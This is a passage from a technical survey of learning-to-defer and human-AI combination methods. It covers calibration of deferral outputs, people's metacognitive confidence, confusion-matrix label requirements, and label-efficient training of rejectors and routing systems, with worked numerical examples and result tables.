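Even with the right features, the way a rejector is trained can make it give impossible probabilities. The number of errors changes in jumps, which makes it hard for a learning algorithm to reduce gradually, so designers minimise a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate loss trains a network with one output for each class and an extra output for "defer", and these outputs add up to one.

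During training, the true class always pulls its own output up, and "defer" gets an equal pull whenever the person was right. The pulls on the classes have a total weight of 1, and the pull on "defer" has a weight of P(right), the person's chance of being right. At the optimum, therefore,

defer output = P(right) ÷ (1 + P(right)), which means P(right) = defer output ÷ (1 − defer output).

If the reader has a 0.80 chance of being right and the true probabilities of the two classes are 0.75 and 0.25, the three outputs should be 0.44 for "defer", 0.42 and 0.14. "Defer" is the largest, so the case correctly goes to the reader. In practice, however, the defer output is not constrained to stay below 0.5, and above 0.5 it implies that the reader's chance of being right exceeds 1. Small errors in the defer output also produce larger errors in the implied chance. For example, an output of 0.47 instead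 of 0.44 implies a chance of 0.89 instead of 0.80.

Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the rest. On 39.4% of the test images, the implied chance that the expert was right was greater than 1. With those values capped at 1, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 7.58%, compared with more than 30% when the defer output was used directly as the estimate.

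Their alternative trains a separate yes-or-no output for each class and another for whether the expert is right, which keeps every estimate between 0 and 1. It reduced the ECE to 3.01% without a loss of accuracy, but the class probabilities no longer add up to one. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, later showed that the problem comes from the loss treating "defer" symmetrically with the classes, not from using outputs that add up to one. They propose an asymmetric loss that gives valid estimates.

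A system that only compares the outputs to decide who answers can work well with the original loss. Valid probabilities matter when the system has to report the risk of error to a doctor or weigh the person's accuracy against the cost of their time. But valid probabilities don't guarantee good delegation. Verma and Nalisnick check whether an expert is right in 70% of the cases for which the estimate is 70%. A rejector that gave 0.725 for every one of A's scans would pass this test perfectly and still withhold the clear scans from A.

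### If a system can predict the person, does it still need them?

The demand for finer groups brings back the argument that a perfect rejector would make the person unnecessary. The more expert the person, the more of their behaviour the rejector has to capture, and a system that captured all of it could give the person's answers itself. Nalisnick and colleagues accept much of this argument, and they assume that the system cannot model the person's answers well, because otherwise a model could replace the person.

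The argument fails when the person has hidden information. In the example with symptoms, a model given only the scans can predict exactly how often the reader will answer "disease" on these scans, which is 35% of the time. But if the model imitated the reader by giving that answer at random for 35% of patients, it would be right only 54.5% of the time, compared with the reader's 67%. The reader does better because they have information that isn't in the scans.

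At the other extreme, the person has no hidden information and the AI already gives the true probabilities. The AI should then take every case, and no one needs to model the person. If the probability of disease is 0.75 and the person answers "disease" on 90% of such scans, the person is right with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70. This is a weighted average of the class probabilities, so it can never exceed the largest of them, which is the accuracy the AI gets by choosing the most likely class.

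Most real systems lie between these extremes. The person and the AI may see the same picture, but the person interprets some of it better. The argument has some force here, because a model that could predict the person's answers from the picture would classify those cases better than the current AI. But a rejector needs much less than that. It may learn from past results that people do well on blurred photographs of animals, without being able to identify the animal in any of them. Predicting that the person will be wrong also doesn't reveal the right answer. With 16 classes, 15 possibilities remain even after the person has answered.

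With two classes the gap is smaller. If a model could predict both the reader's answer and whether it was correct, those predictions would give the true class, since a wrong "disease" means "no disease". So the argument holds only when the system records everything the person uses and can predict their answers. The chess models, which had tens of thousands of games from some players, predicted at most 58% of an individual's moves.

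### What should people's confidence be able to do?

A label alone leaves out part of what a person knows, and asking for their confidence could recover some of it. The usual objection, that people judge their own confidence badly, covers two faults, only one of which is serious.

Suppose one reader is right on 80% of the scans where they claim to be 95% sure, and on 55% of the scans where they claim to be 80% sure. They are overconfident, but the system can look up their past results and replace 95% with 80% and 80% with 55%. A second reader who is right 70% of the time and claims to be 70% sure of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but their confidence rating never helps to decide which answers to trust.

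The second reader lacks metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to be more confident when right than when wrong. One measure of it is an AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly. Li and Steyvers (2025) point out in *Beyond Accuracy* that designers can often correct an AI's calibration after training, but usually have to change the model or its training to improve its sensitivity.

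In *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, the same researchers paired participants from ImageNet-16H with 20 versions of the AI models. They converted each person's low, medium and high confidence ratings into that person's accuracy at each level, then followed either the person or the AI, whichever was more likely to be right. For people of equal accuracy, higher metacognitive sensitivity led to better combined results. Some people contributed more than others who were more accurate, because their confidence was more informative. The average effect was small. If the reported coefficient of 0.06 is in raw units, raising a person's sensitivity, measured as AUC, by 0.10 adds about 0.6 percentage points to the combined accuracy.

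Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used confidence in a simpler way. For a choice between two options, their model is

log odds of the first option = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M.

Here x_H is the person's confidence, positive if they chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. x_M is the same for the AI. The weights β_H and β_M are learned from past cases and reflect how accurate the person and the AI are and how informative their confidence is. Adding another person or AI takes only one more term.

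In one test, 171 neuroscience experts and three Llama 2 language models had to tell the real abstract of a study from a version with altered results. The models were slightly more accurate than the experts, but adding an expert improved every team of models. When Yáñez and colleagues ignored everyone's confidence, accuracy fell, and teams with an expert were no longer reliably better than teams of models alone. The Llama 2 models date from 2023, and the researchers had tried other models that did better on this test. They chose Llama 2 because a much stronger model might leave the experts nothing to add.

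On the noisy images of ImageNet-16H, ignoring confidence made no difference to teams of a person and an AI. This is surprising because Steyvers and colleagues had found, on the same images, that the AI's confidence improved the combination more than the person's did. Yáñez and colleagues attribute their result to the AI models giving nearly all of their answers a high probability. Their formula may also have contributed, because it uses the probability itself, so 0.99 and 0.9999 count almost the same. In the confusion-matrix formula, an answer with a probability of 0.9999 takes a hundred times as much evidence to overrule as one with 0.99.

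### The AI's confidence in assistance

In assistance, the person does the combining, so the AI's confidence has to help the person decide when to accept its answer. Li and Steyvers work out how much it could help an ideal user. The user keeps their own answer when the AI's confidence is below a certain switching point and takes the AI's answer otherwise. If the AI's accuracy is θ and the user's is always c,

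accuracy with advice = c × [θ × Φ(r) + (1 − θ) × Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)].

Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switching point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. When d is larger, the AI's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones better, and the user avoids more of its mistakes.

In a test of the idea, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a short animation. Each person answered, saw the answer and confidence of one of five simulated AIs, could change their answer, and then learned the correct one. The last column applies the formula to a user who is right 55% of the time without advice, which was the average across all participants.

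| AI's accuracy | AI's AUC | People alone | People with advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The AI that was right 55% of the time helped people more than three AIs that were right 66% of the time, because its confidence showed them when to ignore it. People came close to the ideal, but they had 100 rounds of immediate feedback to learn what the AI's confidence meant, whereas a radiologist may wait months to find out whether the AI was right.

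Better calibration alone has helped less consistently. Nalisnick and colleagues cite one study in which people tended to do better when the AI's stated confidence was skewed, and another in which seeing confidence scores helped whether or not they were calibrated. They also cite a theoretical explanation. If the person knows something the AI does not, an AI that is calibrated over all cases can still mislead them on the cases where they feel unsure. When the AI states 70% confidence, it should be right 70% of the time among those cases, and also among the cases where the person feels certain. To calibrate an AI this way, a designer needs people's confidence ratings as well as their answers.

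## How many labels does each approach need, and who has to supply them?

Modelling human error can require three kinds of labels, often from different people. The readers label the scans that the clinic uses to estimate their error rates. Someone else, such as a pathologist or a panel of senior radiologists, supplies the ground truth for those scans. Once the system is running, it may also need new labels from the readers every day.

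Existing records can make the ground truth look easier to obtain than it is. If a clinic takes biopsies only from patients whose scans a reader called "disease", it never finds the cases the reader missed, so its records show the reader's sensitivity as 100%.

### Sampling error in a confusion matrix

A confusion matrix for K classes has K × (K − 1) free entries, because each row must sum to one. That is 2 entries for two classes, 90 for ten and 240 for sixteen.

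In ImageNet-16H, each participant gave about 200 labels, which is fewer than the entries in one matrix and only 12.5 per class. The standard error of an estimated rate is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

where p is the true rate and n is the number of labelled cases of that class. If a participant is right on 80% of bears, 12.5 bears give a standard error of 0.11, so an estimate anywhere between 0.69 and 0.91 would be unremarkable. Pooling all the participants gives about 1,800 labels per class and a standard error of about 0.01, but the precise figure is then an average over people who may differ widely.

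Rare mistakes are harder to estimate. If the participant calls 3% of bears "dog", there is a 68% chance that 12.5 bears include no such mistake, which makes the raw estimate zero. If the mistake happens once, the estimate is 8%. This is why Liu and Wang's unshrunken matrices did badly when labels were scarce.

Reducing the standard error from 0.11 to 0.03 takes about 180 cases per class. With sixteen classes, each person must supply more than 2,800 labels. In a clinic where a quarter of scans show disease, measuring a reader's sensitivity this precisely takes about 710 unselected scans. In a screening programme where 1% show disease, it takes about 17,800. The clinic can avoid most of this work by picking scans with known disease from its archive. Each row of the matrix describes only one true class, so changing the mix of classes does not bias the estimates, provided readers don't become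 more willing to report disease because they see it more often.

### Can ten labelled cases be enough?

Kerrigan and colleagues report that as few as ten labelled cases are enough to estimate their combination model effectively. That is surprisingly few compared with the numbers above. On CIFAR-10H, the model has 90 free entries in the confusion matrix and one temperature.

The evidence is a set of learning curves, which plot the human-AI combination's error rate on new images against the number of labelled cases used to fit it. The combination beat both the person and the AI after very few cases. Each labelled case consists of a person's label, the AI's probabilities and the ground-truth label, so ten cases require ten human labels and ten ground-truth labels.

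The method can start with so few because it begins with a prior, an estimate made before any human labels arrive. The prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which works like the imaginary ratings that Liu and Wang added to each judge's record. For every true class y, it gives a weight α[y,h] to each possible answer h, with one value for the right answer and a smaller one shared by all the wrong answers. The estimate is then

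C[y,h] = (n[y,h] + α[y,h] − 1) ÷ (the sum of n[y,k] + α[y,k] − 1 over all answers k),

where n[y,h] is the number of cases of class y that people labelled h. Kerrigan and colleagues choose the weights so that, with no labels at all, the diagonal equals the AI's accuracy on its training images. This costs no human labels, but it assumes that people are about as accurate as the AI and make every mistake equally often.

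Suppose the prior puts the diagonal at 0.90 and counts as much as ten real labels per class. One correct label for a class raises its diagonal entry to 0.91, and one wrong label lowers it to 0.82. Ten images drawn at random from ten classes leave three or four classes with no example, so those rows don't change.

Ten labels also provide very little evidence about which classes people confuse. People mislabel 4.62% of CIFAR-10H images, so ten labels have a 62% chance of containing no mistakes. Any mistakes usually provide evidence about only one of the 90 possible confusions. The early gain must therefore come mostly from the prior and the AI's probabilities.

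The temperature is much easier to learn because it is a single number. It also has a prior, centred on about 1.65 on the assumption that the AI is overconfident. The table shows the expected calibration error, in percentage points, after fitting on ten cases and on about 5,000.

| Images and AI model | AI alone, raw | AI alone, 10 cases | AI alone, 5,000 cases | Combination, 10 cases | Combination, 5,000 cases |
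|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H, ResNet-110 | 5.23 | 3.03 | 2.99 | 1.30 | 1.76 |
| ImageNet-16H, lowest noise, VGG-19 | 8.54 | 7.30 | 7.15 | 3.91 | 4.01 |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise, VGG-19 | 11.81 | 7.34 | 7.29 | 10.21 | 8.46 |
| ImageNet-16H, highest noise, GoogLeNet | 11.98 | 6.78 | 6.54 | 11.33 | 7.98 |

Ten cases calibrate the AI about as well as 5,000 do in every row. They are also enough for the combination in the first two rows, but not at the highest noise level. Because extra cases hardly change the AI's calibration, most of the remaining improvement at that level must come from a better confusion matrix. The prior fits poorly there because people are wrong on 40% of the images, while the two AI models are wrong on only 22% and 27%.

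A simpler version of the method describes the person with one number, their overall accuracy, and spreads their errors evenly over the wrong classes. Kerrigan and colleagues found that this version needs very few labels but often levels off at a higher error rate than the full confusion matrix. Knowing which classes people confuse therefore helps, but mainly once there are enough labels to learn it.

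More flexible methods need even more labels. Logistic regression, with 288 weights for sixteen classes, beat the confusion matrix on ImageNet-16H only after several hundred labelled cases. On CIFAR-10H, it levelled off at a higher error rate than the matrix.

Ten cases can therefore be enough to start combining answers when people and the AI are similarly accurate, but they are far too few to establish how a particular person errs across ten classes.

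### Learning the matrix without ground truth

Kerrigan and colleagues also fit the combination without ground truth. Their method extends the Dawid-Skene algorithm by using the AI's probabilities as the second opinion, so it needs only one human label per case.

The algorithm still alternates between estimating the true classes and estimating the matrix, but it also adjusts the temperature in each round. This can work because the way a reader's answers vary with the AI's probabilities should depend on the reader's error rates. Suppose the reader answers "disease" for 74% of the scans that the AI gives a 0.9 probability of disease, and for 26% of the scans that it gives a 0.1 probability. If the AI's probabilities are correct, only a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.20 fit both figures, since 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.74 and 0.1 × 0.80 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.26.

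If the AI is overconfident, however, the method can attribute the AI's mistakes to the reader. Suppose only 80% of the first group and as many as 20% of the second are diseased. The same reader then answers "disease" for 68% and 32% of them. If the AI's probabilities were correct, these answers would imply a sensitivity of 0.725 and a false-alarm rate of 0.275. A temperature of about 1.6 would correct the AI's probabilities and recover the reader's true rates, but both explanations fit the answers on these two groups equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior on the temperature.

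The method also assumes that the reader's and the AI's errors are conditionally independent given the true label. If the two misread the same scans, the reader's estimated error rates will be too low.

In the learning curves, this version needed more human labels than the one with ground truth, but it still learned a combination that beat both the person and the AI. Using more human labels in place of ground truth makes sense for a clinic where a reader can label a case in a minute and a biopsy is expensive and invasive. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (2024) describes a system for delegation that learns from several people's imperfect labels on the training cases, without clean reference labels.

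### Training a rejector on fewer answers

The usual way to train a rejector requires both the ground truth and the person's answer for every training case. A new radiologist would have to read the whole training set before the system could delegate to them. DeCCaF needs only one analyst's answer per case, and Maia4All needs about 20 games from a new player, but both depend on many records from other people.

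In *Learning to Defer with Limited Expert Predictions*, Hemmer, Thede and colleagues (2023) instead fill in the missing answers before training the rejector. They first train a network on the true classes, so that it learns to describe each image with a short list of numbers. A second model uses those numbers and the few real answers to predict whether the person would be right on each remaining image. If it predicts that they would, the system records the true class as the person's answer; otherwise, it records one of the other classes at random.

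The second model also learns from images the person never labelled. When it makes a confident prediction for one of these images, it uses that prediction as the training label for a heavily distorted copy. This assumes that a person who is right about one image will usually be right about similar ones.

With six real answers per class, three existing delegation methods reached about 99% of the accuracy they achieved with a full set of answers. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 classes merged into 20, this took 120 answers instead of 40,000. On chest X-rays, a real radiologist gave 12 answers about whether an X-ray showed a certain kind of cloudiness in the lungs.

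A system that reaches 99% of a fully trained system's accuracy can still lose much of the gain from delegation. If the AI alone were right 88% of the time and the fully trained system 90%, such a system would be right 89.1% of the time, losing nearly half of the two-point gain. In the X-ray experiments, the systems were still more accurate than both the radiologist and the AI.

The X-ray results also don't show that 12 readings were enough to learn where the radiologist errs. Hemmer and colleagues scored the predictions of whether the radiologist was "right" or "wrong" using a measure that mainly reflects how often a prediction of "right" is correct. The score was 92.6 with 12 readings and 92.0 with 500, but a model that predicted "right" for every X-ray would score about 93 if the radiologist were right on 91% of them.

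Because the wrong answers are random, the completed records contain almost no information about which classes a person confuses. This doesn't harm a rejector, but it makes them unsuitable for estimating a confusion matrix for combination. The method still needs the ground truth for every training case.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) treats each missing answer as a hidden variable instead of filling it in once. Its algorithm alternates between estimating the probabilities of the missing answers and retraining the rejector, the AI and a model of each expert. Later rounds can therefore correct an early mistake about an expert, which would remain if the rejector were trained on filled-in answers.

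The table compares three approaches. One uses only the existing answers, another first fills in the missing ones, as Hemmer and colleagues do, and the third treats the missing answers as hidden variables. Each score is the system's accuracy, in percent, averaged over the full range of the AI's share of cases, from none to all.

| Images and experts | Answers missing | Existing answers only | Gaps filled in first | Hidden variables |
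|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | None | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 30% | 72.8 | 67.4 | 73.3 |
| CIFAR-100, two simulated experts | 70% | 67.7 | 66.5 | 71.2 |
| Chaoyang (medical images), two real experts | None | 89.5 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| Chaoyang (medical images), two real experts | 30% | 87.5 | 86.9 | 90.5 |
| Chaoyang (medical images), two real experts | 70% | 87.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 |
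| MiceBone (microscope images), eight real experts | None | 79.6 | 79.6 | 79.6 |
| MiceBone (microscope images), eight real experts | 30% | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| MiceBone (microscope images), eight real experts | 70% | 81.3 | 82.6 | 83.1 |

On CIFAR-100, filling in the gaps gave worse results than leaving them. The simulated experts made random mistakes on half of the broad classes, so an expert could be right about one image and wrong about a very similar one, contrary to the assumption behind filling in the gaps. Abercrombie and colleagues' repeated-labelling test showed that real people are also inconsistent, so the same problem could arise outside a simulation.

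On MiceBone, every approach did better with missing answers than with complete data. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to experts whose accuracy differed between the training and test images. With complete data, the system tended to favour the expert who did best in training but less well on the test, so the result doesn't mean that missing answers are harmless.

Even with 70% of the answers missing, each expert has labelled 30% of the training images, far more than six per class. The method also trains a separate model for each expert, so large teams require a lot of computation.

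For larger teams, *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) uses one model for everyone. Given a few of a person's past answers and the correct answers, the model predicts whether that person will be right on a new image. The system uses these predictions to fill in everyone's missing answers, then trains a rejector of the kind Tailor and colleagues developed for new experts.

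With 100 labels per expert, the system classified about 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 76% for a deliberately weak AI alone. Ramgolam and colleagues report that 50 labels closed most of the gap to a system trained on every answer. The results held for experts who had not taken part in training, although the system needed 50 labelled examples from each.

The ten experts in this test were simulated and unusually easy to learn. On CIFAR-10, each was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two. One label per class would show where such an expert errs, so 50 labels are more than enough. Ramgolam and colleagues warn that their method needs a person to be consistently right or consistently wrong on each kind of image in the small starting set. A reader who misjudges 60% of healthy dense scans, and not always the same ones, would not meet this condition.

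A designer who has not yet collected any expert answers can also choose which ones to request. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that asks at most one expert about each training case. The algorithm keeps a set of candidate rules for delegation. For each case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to request that expert's answer if the remaining rules disagree about that expert. It then discards rules that have done clearly worse than the best one.

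Asking selectively would bias the results towards cases where the rules disagree, so the algorithm gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request. If it picks one of four experts at random and then has a 50% chance of asking, the chance of getting that expert's answer is one in eight, so the answer counts eight times.

DeSalvo and colleagues used fewer than 40% of the queries to match the accuracy of a system that asks every expert about every case. Some of this saving comes from asking only one expert per case, which with four experts already limits the queries to 25%. In theory, the number of queries can grow roughly with the square root of the number of cases, but only if some candidate rule delegates almost perfectly. The analysis also assumes that at least one expert is right on every case. Like the three methods above, this one needs the true answer to every training case.

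### Paying for answers in daily use

Daily use can soon require more human answers than training. If a clinic measures a reader on 710 scans and then uses a combination system to read 100 scans a day, after eight days the daily work will have required more answers than the measurement did. Combining several people's answers on every scan requires even more.

*PLACO* tries to reduce this cost by guessing what each person would answer before deciding whom to ask. It uses each person's own confusion matrix and the AI's probabilities:

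P(person answers h | m) = the sum of C[y,h] × P(y | m) over all classes y.

If the AI gives a scan a 0.40 probability of disease, Reader A has a 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.35 = 0.59 chance of answering "disease". Reader B's chance is 0.40 × 0.65 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.29. The system therefore predicts that A will answer "disease" and B "no disease".

From everyone's guessed answers, it chooses a provisional true class. It then gives each person who is right at least half the time a score based on

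s = (the matrix entry for the guessed answer, given the provisional class) + 2 × (the person's accuracy on their worst class).

In the version without a fixed budget, the system asks everyone whose score s is above 1.5 for a real answer. If nobody qualifies, it asks the person with the highest score. It then combines the real answers with the AI's probabilities and discards the guesses.

The guesses matched people's actual answers only 25% to 35% of the time, yet the final accuracy was about the same as that of a method given everyone's answers before choosing whom to include. The formula for s helps explain why poor guesses did so little harm. A person who is right more than 75% of the time on every class always scores above 1.5, whatever the guess, and a person who is right less than half the time is normally not asked, so the guesses matter mainly for people in between.

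This also limits the savings. For Readers A and B, who are each right on 65% of scans in their worst class, the formula gives a score above 1.5 whatever probability the AI gives, so the clinic would pay for both readers on every scan, even when the AI was almost certain. A budget would prevent this, and *PLACO* has a version that chooses the best-scoring people the budget allows. In the tests, a tight budget lowered accuracy, but less in larger teams.

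The tests used between 5 and 15 simulated people with accuracies from 30% to 90%, so there were many weak members to leave out. Each person's price was random. The AI models were right on only 57% of CIFAR-10H images and 43% of ImageNet-16H images. A real team of competent readers with a strong AI would probably save less by leaving out its weakest members. It could save more by letting the AI answer easy cases alone, which *PLACO* never does.

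It also needs a confusion matrix for each person before it can save anything. The comparison of accuracy and cost used matrices estimated from 5,000 CIFAR-10H or 2,500 ImageNet-16H images. If 15 people each had to label 5,000 images first, the organisation would pay for 75,000 labels before the system made its first choice.

Choosing the most accurate people can also overload them. In one test on the Chaoyang images, a system by Nguyen and colleagues sent 46% of all cases to the best of three experts, who was right 99% of the time. Dividing the human work almost evenly reduced that expert's share to 26% and lowered the system's accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%. They argue that the even split is often preferable, because nobody knows whether the best expert would stay as accurate with so much work.

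Answers collected in daily use can also improve the error model, but they are incomplete. Dang and colleagues point out that a running system can check whether an expert was right only if it asked that expert. If a reader has a bad first week and the system stops sending them scans, it can't detect any later improvement. Dang and colleagues' method therefore includes some randomness in its choices, so it occasionally sends a case to someone who doesn't currently look like the best option.

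A system can start with no labelled cases. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues, 2026), the system represents each incoming question as a point in space and sends questions to an expert until it has learned which regions correspond to which answer. Its most cautious version answers by itself only when a new question falls between earlier questions that the expert answered the same way.

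This saves the most labels when a few numbers are enough to describe a question. With two numbers per question, the number of labels needed in theory grows like the square of the logarithm of the number of questions, which is about 190 for a million questions. With ten numbers, the logarithm is raised to the tenth power, which gives far more than a million, so the formula no longer guarantees any saving. Réveillard and colleagues also offer a version that guesses more often and suits the much longer descriptions that language models produce.

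The method needs no separate ground truth because it assumes the expert is always right. If the expert is wrong even once, the system may extend a region to questions that don't belong there. It then answers those questions wrongly without consulting anyone, so it receives no feedback that could reveal the mistake.
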